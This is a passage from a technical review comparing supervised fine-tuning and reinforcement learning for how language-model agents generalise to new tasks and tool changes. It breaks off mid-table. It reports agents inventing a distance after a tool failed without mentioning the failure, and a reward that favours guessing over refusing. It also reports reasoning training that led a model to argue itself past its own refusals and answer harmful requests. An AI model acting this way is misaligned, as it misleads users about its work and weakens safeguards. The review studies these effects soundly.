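For a harder test, Ferraz and colleagues trained only on the easier ALFWorld task types and held out the harder ones completely. They also tried putting two expert trajectories from similar tasks in the agent's prompt, either only during testing or during both training and testing. The table shows success rates in per cent.

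| Model | Trained types | Held-out types | Held-out types, examples in testing | Held-out types, examples in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, long context | 98.6 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

Without examples, every model did far worse on the held-out types. The models in the last column were trained with the same supervised loss, but on demonstrations that had other demonstrations in the prompt, so they could learn to use worked examples as well as to repeat actions. The examples at test time came from the held-out types, so those tasks were less unfamiliar than "held-out" suggests. When there were no examples to retrieve, the Ministral model trained with examples lost its advantage over the one trained without them. Gains were smaller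 on ScienceWorld, where Gemma had none.

The drop in the third column combines the effects of novelty and difficulty, because the held-out task types were also harder. Before any training, the Ministral model solved 8.2% of the easier tasks and none of the harder ones, so the harder tasks it solved after training on the easier types were an improvement.

An experiment with reinforcement learning separates the two better. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four ALFWorld task types, including heating an object, and held out two, cooling an object and moving two objects. Before training, the model succeeded at 44.8% of heating tasks and 42.8% of cooling tasks. After training, it succeeded at 86.6% and 58.1%. Most of the gap after training must come from practice, since the two tasks differ in little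 more than the appliance.

The success rate on moving two objects rose from 21.2% to 36.0%, so the gain on each new task type was about 15 points. Jiang and colleagues got better results with a method they call Meta-RL, in which the agent makes up to three attempts at a task, writes a reflection after each failure, and earns credit in early attempts for success in later ones. It reached 81.0% on cooling and 50.2% on moving two objects. How well reinforcement learning agents handle new tasks can thus depend greatly on what the training rewards.

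### The OpenAgent tests

These experiments change several things at once. To study a setting they call OpenAgent, Lv and colleagues instead built a sandbox and changed one part of it at a time. The sandbox has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One turns a phone number into a place name, another turns a name into coordinates, and others return districts, distances or ticket prices. An agent that has a phone number and needs coordinates must therefore make two calls, and the longest tasks take six. The names are random strings, so a model can't answer from memory.

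One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks, once with supervised fine-tuning for 800 steps and once with GRPO for 280 steps, using similar amounts of computation. The GRPO reward was 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for correct formatting. The 880 test tasks used a separate set of places, so even the unchanged test consisted of new instances.

Some of the changes need explaining:

- *Renamed tools* keep their descriptions but get a synonym or a random code, such as "Tool_c3d8", for a name.
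- *Forbidden familiar tools* keep their names but get new descriptions. The ticket-price tool, for example, now calculates only service fees, and a new tool gives the ticket price.
- *Redirection* means that a tool replies that it is unavailable and names a replacement.
- *Reversed dependencies* change which information the agent needs first. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number and a phone number back to a name. In the test, a name leads to a phone number, a phone number to coordinates and coordinates to a name.

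The table gives the percentage of right answers. Where Lv and colleagues changed two or three tools separately, it shows the average.

| Change | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request reworded | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tool renamed with a synonym | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool renamed with a random code | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
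| Familiar tool forbidden | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Tool redirects to another | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Discount rate changed | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Dependencies reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical domain | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

GRPO did better than the supervised model on every shift except the two changes to the request, and the gap was widest for redirection and the medical domain. When the request was padded with small talk, GRPO's score fell from 91.4% to 61.0%, while the supervised model's fell by only seven points.

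Lv and colleagues attribute the supervised model's failures to "symbolic anchoring": it ties actions to names and ignores descriptions. In their worst case, the forbidden ticket-price tool, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%. The model also made some odd reasoning errors. In one transcript, it had to recover an original price from a discounted price of 18.8. It correctly noted that the new rate was 0.1, then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94. The right answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2, a rate from the training tasks, gives 94.

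The supervised model also had trouble with feedback. When the distance tool returned a message that it now required "mode=3", the GRPO model repeated the call with that value, while the supervised model made up a meaning for mode 3 and called an unrelated tool.

However, every call in the supervised demonstrations worked, whereas the GRPO model received basic error codes from the sandbox whenever one of its calls failed in training. This practice in reading error codes could explain much of its advantage on feedback, even if GRPO itself added nothing. The DAgger results are consistent with this explanation.

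The supervised model also beat the untrained one in every row of the table. It lost a larger share of its accuracy under many of the changes, but a developer choosing between them would still want it.

#### Reversed dependencies and fatal errors

Both trained models kept less than half of their normal accuracy when dependencies were reversed, and their transcripts often reflected the old order even though the tool descriptions gave the new one. The narrow gap between the two models in the table depends on when training stopped. The supervised model scored between 13% and 17% after 200, 400 and 600 steps, below the untrained model, then 39.7% at step 800. The GRPO model stayed between 37% and 45% throughout.

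In a fatal error, a tool that the agent needs stops working and nothing can replace it, so the agent should say that it can't finish the task. The untrained model did so in 12.2% of cases and the supervised model in 0.2%, so supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated a useful behaviour that the model already had.

GRPO models also rarely refused, but their transcripts differed from the supervised model's. After the distance tool failed, the supervised model reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres without mentioning the failure. The GRPO model noted that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". At other times it did refuse. A refund agent of this kind might note that the date tool is down, then deny the refund based on a guess of 34 days.

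Lv and colleagues blame the reward, which was designed as if every task had an answer. When an answer exists, a well-formatted guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $0.8p+0.2$ on average, whereas a well-formatted refusal earns 0.2. A guess therefore never scores lower than a refusal, so the model has no incentive to learn when to refuse.

### Demonstrations with perturbations

The results so far seem to make a fairly strong case for reinforcement learning, but Lv and colleagues then changed the demonstrations while keeping the supervised loss. They mixed perturbed trajectories into the clean data, at a default ratio of 0.3. One group inserted unexpected feedback, such as a redirection or a notice that a value was out of date, followed by the right response. Another inserted a fatal error followed by a refusal. A third reworded the names and descriptions of tools.

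For the refund agent, a developer would insert a notice after the call to the date tool that the tool has closed, then demonstrate a call to its replacement. This doesn't require anyone to mark any action as worse.

The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unchanged test, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as −50. The last column shows the percentage of fatal errors after which the model refused.

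| Demonstrations | Familiar tool forbidden | Tool redirects | Medical domain | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three perturbations | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

Lv and colleagues label the third column as reversed dependencies, but its figures for clean demonstrations match their detailed results for the medical domain, where accuracy fell from 82.3% to 59.2%. The supervised model lost 52% under reversed dependencies. It is therefore unclear whether perturbed demonstrations help with the one tool change that neither method handled. The 45.3% loss for redirection is also larger than in the detailed results, where losses range from 21% to 41% depending on the tool.

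Even so, the improvement is very large. Its strength as evidence of generalisation depends on how similar the training perturbations were to the tests. An automatic process generated the perturbations without using the specific variations in the test set. But both the training data and the tests include redirections and fatal errors, so the model only had to recognise new instances of familiar kinds of disruption.

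The single-perturbation rows support this reading, because each kind of training helped mainly with the problem it resembled. A model trained to respond to unexpected feedback almost never refused after a fatal error, and one trained to refuse still followed redirections poorly.

Training on demonstrations with reworded tools generalized further. These demonstrations taught the model that a tool's name can change, but they also reduced the loss from forbidden tools, which keep their names and change their purpose, from 50.4% to 14.9%, presumably because the model had learned to read the descriptions. The loss in the medical domain fell as well, but that test is easier than it sounds because the new domain is close to a thorough renaming. Each medical tool corresponds to one of the map tools and takes its place in the same chain.

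A model that refuses 99.6% of impossible tasks might also refuse possible ones, which the refusal rate doesn't measure because it covers only impossible tasks. However, the small loss under redirection suggests that the model did not give up whenever it saw an error.

Lv and colleagues also repeated the main comparison between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with a live driving-distance service instead of the sandbox's distance tool, and found the same broad patterns. They did not add the perturbations to GRPO training, which might have benefited too, and they did not test preference training. The main lesson for the argument about preference training is that many failures that look like limits of the supervised loss came from gaps in the demonstrations. Developers can fill these gaps for changes they foresee, but changes nobody thought of are harder to address.

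### Reinforcement learning in new environments

If reinforcement learning teaches general skills, an agent trained in one environment should also do better in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using GRPO on two Qwen2.5 models. They trained a separate agent in each of five environments and tested each agent in all five. The environments were WebShop, SearchQA, ALFWorld, TextCraft (a text game about making items from ingredients) and BabyAI (a small grid world in which an agent follows instructions). The table shows average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

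| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, an agent gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in each of the others. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points. Most transfer was positive but small, and some was negative.

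Transfer from easier to harder tasks within one environment was far stronger. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The refund agent's developer could reasonably expect training on simple refunds to help with complicated ones, but not with airline bookings.

Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by more than 18 points, plausibly because both environments depend on searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the important details. ALFWorld training gave no such help with SearchQA. In one transcript, an agent trained on ALFWorld kept sending nearly identical searches and getting the same replies until it failed.

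The worst result is the larger model's fall from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they argue that the agent came to depend on the list. This may explain part of the fall, but if it were the only cause, the smaller model should have done worse too. Instead, the same training raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

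Training in several environments worked much better than relying on transfer. An agent trained first on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave results comparable to training on them one after another. All these scores come from environments the agent had trained in, so they show that it can learn several tasks without forgetting earlier ones, but not that it can handle a new one.

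Xi and colleagues did not run supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show which method transfers better between environments. They do show that training an agent on its own scored attempts is not enough to produce general skill. GRPO's corrections can stay largely within the environment where the agent made its mistakes, which weakens the third premise of the argument for preference training, though only by analogy.

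### Varied environments in the demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning can also draw on many environments. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to invent them. From a short description of a person's work or interests, GPT-4o wrote a setting with places, objects, permitted actions and a task, including some irrelevant objects to make mistakes more likely. It then played both the environment and the agent. *AgentRefine* required each trajectory to contain at least two mistakes with corrections, and left the mistaken turns out of the loss.

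They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this data and compared it with two models trained on existing collections of agent demonstrations, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym. PDDL is a set of planning puzzles, and Jericho is a set of text adventures. The table shows success rates in per cent, and an asterisk marks an environment that also appeared in the model's training data.

| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
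|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2* | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentGym | 61.9* | 47.3* | 18.9* | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

Agent-FLAN and AgentGym did well in the environments they had trained on and mostly badly elsewhere. Even in ALFWorld, where Agent-FLAN was strongest, Fu and colleagues disrupted it by reordering the descriptions of the available actions. AgentRefine had not trained on any of the five environments. It beat Agent-FLAN in all four that were also new to Agent-FLAN, and beat AgentGym in the two that were also new to AgentGym.

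To find out what produced the gain, Fu and colleagues trained further versions on 8,000 examples. When they regenerated the data without mistakes and corrections, success fell from 21.7% to 11.7% on PDDL and from 37.1% to 30.4% on BabyAI, but hardly changed on ALFWorld. Variety alone was therefore not enough to produce the gain. Success fell more when the loss included the mistaken turns, from 48.5% to 29.9% on ALFWorld and from 37.1% to 23.2% on BabyAI.

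The mistakes came from GPT-4o, and there are good reasons to doubt that practice on another model's mistakes teaches a model to catch its own. The benefit may come simply from trajectories in which the environment rejects an action and the agent then tries another, which clean demonstrations never show. This would fit the results from the map sandbox, where demonstrations of unexpected feedback greatly improved the response to redirection.

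The first row of the table shows Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own general-purpose version of the model, which beat AgentRefine on BabyAI without any of this agent data. At 70 billion parameters, the Instruct model equalled AgentRefine on ALFWorld and beat it in the other four environments, with 42.2% against 17.7% on ScienceWorld. Fu and colleagues attribute these results to Meta's extensive alignment data and additional reinforcement learning. They had started from the base models, which lack Meta's additional training, so the comparison doesn't mean that their data made a good agent worse. But varied demonstrations gave the larger model less general ability than Meta's broader training did.

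## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

In Lv and colleagues' map sandbox, the supervised agent kept choosing tools by name after their purpose had changed, while the GRPO agent coped better. This fits an already well-known claim. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task, and has since drawn several detailed replies. None of this evidence tests DPO. It is relevant to preference training only because it may explain why some training carries over to new tasks and some doesn't.

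### A card game and a walk through the city

Chu and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. In the card game, the model gets four cards and must use each card's value once in a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through real streets and chooses an action at each point. It turns by compass direction ("north", "southeast") in training and by relative direction ("left", "slightly right") in the test.

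In both tasks, the prompt includes the current rule, so the model only has to read it. For the refund agent, a renamed tool would be like the new turning commands, and a tool that keeps its name but does something else would be like the new card values.

The reinforcement learning method was PPO, a forerunner of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and used the same amount of computation. The table shows results under the changed rules, in per cent.

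| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The direction of change is the same in every row, but the sizes differ greatly. Reinforcement learning added only three or four points on the card game, and the model still failed about 85% of hands. The navigation scores measure accuracy on single steps, so a model scoring 91.8% would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time if its errors were independent. With images, models trained with either method completed at most 1% of whole routes under the changed rule.

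Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules fixed. When they trained on black suits and tested on red ones, reinforcement learning raised success from 23.6% to 41.2%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. When they trained on routes in New York and tested in cities around the world, reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%. That last test has only 18 routes. The gain of 11 routes is hard to dismiss, but the loss is a single route.

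### Where the reinforcement learning started

The shared checkpoint had already been through some supervised fine-tuning. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model on the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers, and the program could not extract a formula to score. Reinforcement learning worked only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model the answer format.

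The experiment therefore compares reinforcement learning with much more supervised fine-tuning, each applied after a little initial supervised fine-tuning. After the initial fine-tuning, the model still chose the right step 80.8% of the time under the changed navigation rule, so the additional fine-tuning caused the damage. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an overtrained checkpoint that scored below 1% per step on the changed rule, the score did not recover.

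Reinforcement learning also let the model try again after a program reported that its answer was wrong, whereas the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning were single perfect answers. Chu and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by fine-tuning on card-game records that included errors and the program's messages. Performance under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that the fault lay in supervised fine-tuning itself, not in the data. But adding errors to the records does not vary the value of a king, so this test leaves out the kind of variety that seems most relevant.

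Retries also account for much of reinforcement learning's gain on the card game. Training improved the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.48 points with one.

In the card game, the example prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the changed rule counts the face cards as 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but as 10 in the answer-format instructions. This small inconsistency may be a misprint in the paper. If the prompts used in the experiments also contained it, a model that kept using 10 was not simply ignoring its instructions.

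### Losing an ability and failing to gain one

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning instead often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

A low score on a new task can mean that training destroyed an ability or that it failed to add one. If the refund agent could answer warranty questions before training and no longer can, mixing warranty questions into the training data would probably help. If it could never handle airline bookings and still can't, the developer needs training that teaches something useful for that task.

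Chu and colleagues' text navigation result is almost entirely about forgetting, because the model began at 80.8%. Their card game result is more about learning, since the starting checkpoint solved few hands under the changed rule and reinforcement learning helped only slightly. The slogan is easy to over-apply because it uses "memorises" and "generalises" for both cases. The third premise of the argument for preference training is that corrections carry over to new tasks. That premise is about gaining abilities, so evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting doesn't establish it.

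### Staying close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting because it changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) found that models forgot more when they learned a new task through supervised fine-tuning than through reinforcement learning, and that forgetting was associated with a larger shift in their output probabilities. They attribute the smaller shift under reinforcement learning to its use of on-policy data. Huan and colleagues also found that their reinforcement learning models stayed closer to the original.

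A short calculation shows why on-policy data should have this effect. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $P$ its probability of producing a successful output. For any policy $q$ that always succeeds,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{success})\big)+\log\frac{1}{P}.$$

The second term is unavoidable for any $q$ that always succeeds. The first term is zero only if $q$ keeps the model's own successful outputs in their original proportions.

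The refund agent counts correctly with probability 0.3, so the nearest policy that always counts correctly is at a distance of $\log(1/0.3)\approx 1.20$. If a teacher always expresses the correct count in one wording that the refund agent would have used only once in a hundred attempts, an agent that copies this teacher perfectly is at a distance of $\log 100\approx 4.61$. Both agents count from delivery every time, but the second has moved almost four times as far, and the extra distance comes entirely from copying the teacher's wording.

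Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearer solution because it can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces, and the same is true of rejection sampling fine-tuning. If a developer sampled without limit and the model fitted its own successes exactly, it would reach the nearest solution in one round. So this explanation supports using the model's own outputs as training data, but it doesn't show any special benefit from lowering the probability of bad ones. It also explains little about how models gain abilities. If the agent almost never succeeds at a task, $P$ is tiny, and any policy that solves the task is far away.

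### The weight on unlikely tokens

A different explanation concerns the loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite supervised fine-tuning as a peculiar form of reinforcement learning. Take one prompt $x$ with one demonstrated output $y^*$. The update follows the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which equals an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

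Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration would have the same form without the division by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Supervised fine-tuning therefore in effect multiplies the reward by one over the output's probability. This weight is about 3.3 for an output with a probability of 0.3, and 100 for one with a probability of 0.01.

Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss on each target token by that token's current probability:

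$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \operatorname{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\right].$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. The change takes one line of code, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues report that models trained this way generalise better than models trained with the ordinary loss.

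A weight of 100 does not by itself produce a large update. A model that gives an output a probability of 0.01 would sample it only about once in a hundred attempts, so the weight and the rarity cancel. For a single choice with probability $p$, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the target's logit in proportion to $1-p$, which never exceeds 1, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning raises it in proportion to $p(1-p)$.

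| Probability of the target | Supervised fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives likely tokens almost the same weight as standard supervised fine-tuning does, but gives unlikely tokens far less. Whether this helps depends on why a token is unlikely. If the teacher has an unusual way of writing dates, the model has no need to learn it. But if the unlikely token is the delivery date itself, an agent that chooses it 2% of the time will barely learn from the demonstration. Dynamic Fine-Tuning therefore suits a model that mostly knows how to do the task, and could be a poor choice for correcting a firmly held wrong rule.

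### Varied prompts and written reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, the earliest of the three main replies, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Chu and colleagues' card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The training answers gave only the correct move or formula. When the Sokoban test prompts renamed the four moves as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, success fell to zero in every case.

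They then built a fake environment to find out why. The prompt specified numbers for the moves, but the environment accepted only the original words, so an agent that followed its instructions would fail. The Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time and the Llama model 90%, almost as often as on the ordinary puzzle. Both could still solve Sokoban, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

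Lin and colleagues therefore gave each training example its own random words for the four moves and varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they added chains of thought to the demonstrations. The next table shows the Qwen model's success rates in per cent. The columns for renamed moves and harder puzzles each average three tests, and the last column uses the face-card values from Chu and colleagues' test.

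| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, harder puzzles | Cards, as trained | Cards, 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 39 | 61 | 6 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 | 78 | 7 |
| Chains of thought | 100 | 58 | 46 | 95 | 86 |
| Chains of thought, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 57 | 96 | 89 |
| GRPO after brief supervised fine-tuning | 90 | 67 | 27 | 93 | 80 |

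On Sokoban, training on varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed moves. This agrees with the result for reworded tools in the map sandbox. In both cases, a supervised model learned to use its instructions once the training data required it.

Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. In the card game, however, varied prompts alone left the Qwen model at 7% success and the Llama model at 6% on the rule change that Chu and colleagues used. Varied prompts did work when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, raising Qwen's success from about 24% to 71%. Values above 10 also require sums the model never practised, and for those it needed chains of thought.

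Those chains of thought came from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They kept only its correct answers. The best supervised model therefore learned to imitate a model already trained on the game with reinforcement learning. The comparison with GRPO also somewhat favours supervised fine-tuning, because the table has no GRPO run with varied prompts and the Llama model reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban after GRPO, which suggests that the run went badly. Lin and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint for each method by its average over these same tests, which slightly inflates all the scores.

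Lin and colleagues also tested directly whether staying close to the starting model helps, by adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their initial values. At its strongest setting, the penalty raised the Llama model's average with renamed moves from 0% to 59%, so staying close does seem to help the model keep following instructions. But the penalty also lowered success on ordinary Sokoban from 92% to 77% and did not improve results on the hardest puzzles. Without the penalty, the same model trained on varied prompts reached 88% with renamed moves and 91% on ordinary puzzles. A developer who can foresee what will change is therefore better off including that variation in the training prompts than penalising parameter changes.

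### Longer training on better solutions

Lin and colleagues tested variants of the tasks they trained on. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, instead asked whether supervised fine-tuning on mathematics can improve a model at code and science. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, to look for new abilities without also measuring the loss of what Qwen's later training adds. They trained it on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought written by Qwen3-32B, all ending in a correct answer.

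One pass through the data produced results much like those in Huan and colleagues' study. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 44.3%. Coding improved by less than five points, and the share of instructions the model followed fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. Ren and colleagues then trained for eight passes. The table shows averages over three runs, in per cent except for the last column. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science and IFEval tests instruction following.

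| Training steps | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Every score fell sharply, then recovered and passed its starting point. In the main run, LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%. (The paper gives the starting GPQA score as 44.1% in one place and 41.8% in others.) Results after 20 steps would have suggested that training did serious harm, while results after 80 would have suggested weak transfer.

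The last column helps explain the dip. Early in training, the model copied the length of the demonstrations before it could reason usefully at that length. In one example from step 40, it worked on an unmanageable equation until it ran out of tokens, without answering. Some of the dip is therefore probably due to unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge.

Repeating examples improved scores, which counts against the view that supervised fine-tuning merely memorises. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while a single pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches, gave 63.3%. But overtraining with 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics.

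#### What the demonstrations contained

The data mattered as much as the length of training. The next table compares final scores for the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long chains of thought | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, chains of thought removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
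| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long chains of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

In Countdown, as in Chu and colleagues' card game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game involves little mathematics beyond arithmetic, yet training on Countdown demonstrations with long reasoning improved the model at competition mathematics, code and science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the procedure of trying something, checking it and going back carries over to these other tasks. Chu and colleagues' supervised model saw only short answers to the card game, and it got worse when the king's value changed.

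The human solutions often skipped steps, and training on them lowered every score in the table. They come from NuminaMath, a collection that the paper on Dynamic Fine-Tuning also used. That method multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which would give less weight to solutions to which the model assigns low probability, including careless ones. Part of its advantage may therefore come from reducing the effect of poor data, and training on better solutions with the ordinary loss might give the same benefit.

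Weaker models gained much less or got worse. After the same training on long chains of thought, a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Its GPQA answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens, near the limit, so it seems never to have got past the early stage. Size isn't the only factor. InternLM2.5 has 20 billion parameters but started out weaker at mathematics than the Qwen model. Training on the Countdown data raised its score on a set of competition problems by only 0.8 points, compared with 13.7 for Qwen.

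Some of the gains may not come from new abilities. Qwen3-14B-Base answered science questions in about 1,000 tokens before training and 9,000 afterwards, so it may have already known much of the science and learned to think for longer. This hardly matters to a developer who wants a better agent, but it matters for the claim that supervised fine-tuning teaches skills that transfer, because thinking for longer would not help a model that lacked the underlying knowledge.

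#### The cost to safety

The same training raised the share of harmful requests that the model fully answered from 20.0% to 53.7%, on a set of 300 requests. Training on the same mathematical solutions without the chains of thought raised it only to 23.3%, so the chains of thought accounted for most of the increase.

Ren and colleagues found that the model often noted that a request was dangerous, reasoned that its purpose might be educational, and then answered it. By their keyword-based measure, such reasoning appeared in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% after. They suspect that the model had learned to treat its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle to work around. The measure can't prove this, but the comparison with and without chains of thought is well controlled. An unwanted habit can evidently generalise along with a useful one. Long practice at solving hard cases might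 likewise teach the refund agent to reason its way around the 30-day limit.

#### Against GRPO

Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. The better of two GRPO runs scored 19.7% on AIME 2024, 44.0% on LiveCodeBench and 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond, all well below the supervised model's scores. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The two methods used different amounts of computation, and the supervised model learned from a teacher more than twice its size, while the GRPO model had to find every solution itself. GRPO still raised the model's code and science scores, so both methods transferred. The comparison mainly shows how useful a strong teacher is.

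### Equal numbers of attempts

A fairer comparison would give both methods similar attempts to learn from. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, which raised its average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. They point out that earlier comparisons gave the two methods different amounts of training data, but their own first experiment has the same imbalance, since supervised fine-tuning gets one correct solution per problem while GRPO makes eight attempts, right and wrong.

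They built demonstrations from two sources, the stronger model Qwen3-14B and the model that GRPO had just trained. For the larger datasets, they matched GRPO's total of about 138,000 attempts. The table gives the average across the twelve tests.

| Source of demonstrations | One correct attempt per problem | Attempts matched to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
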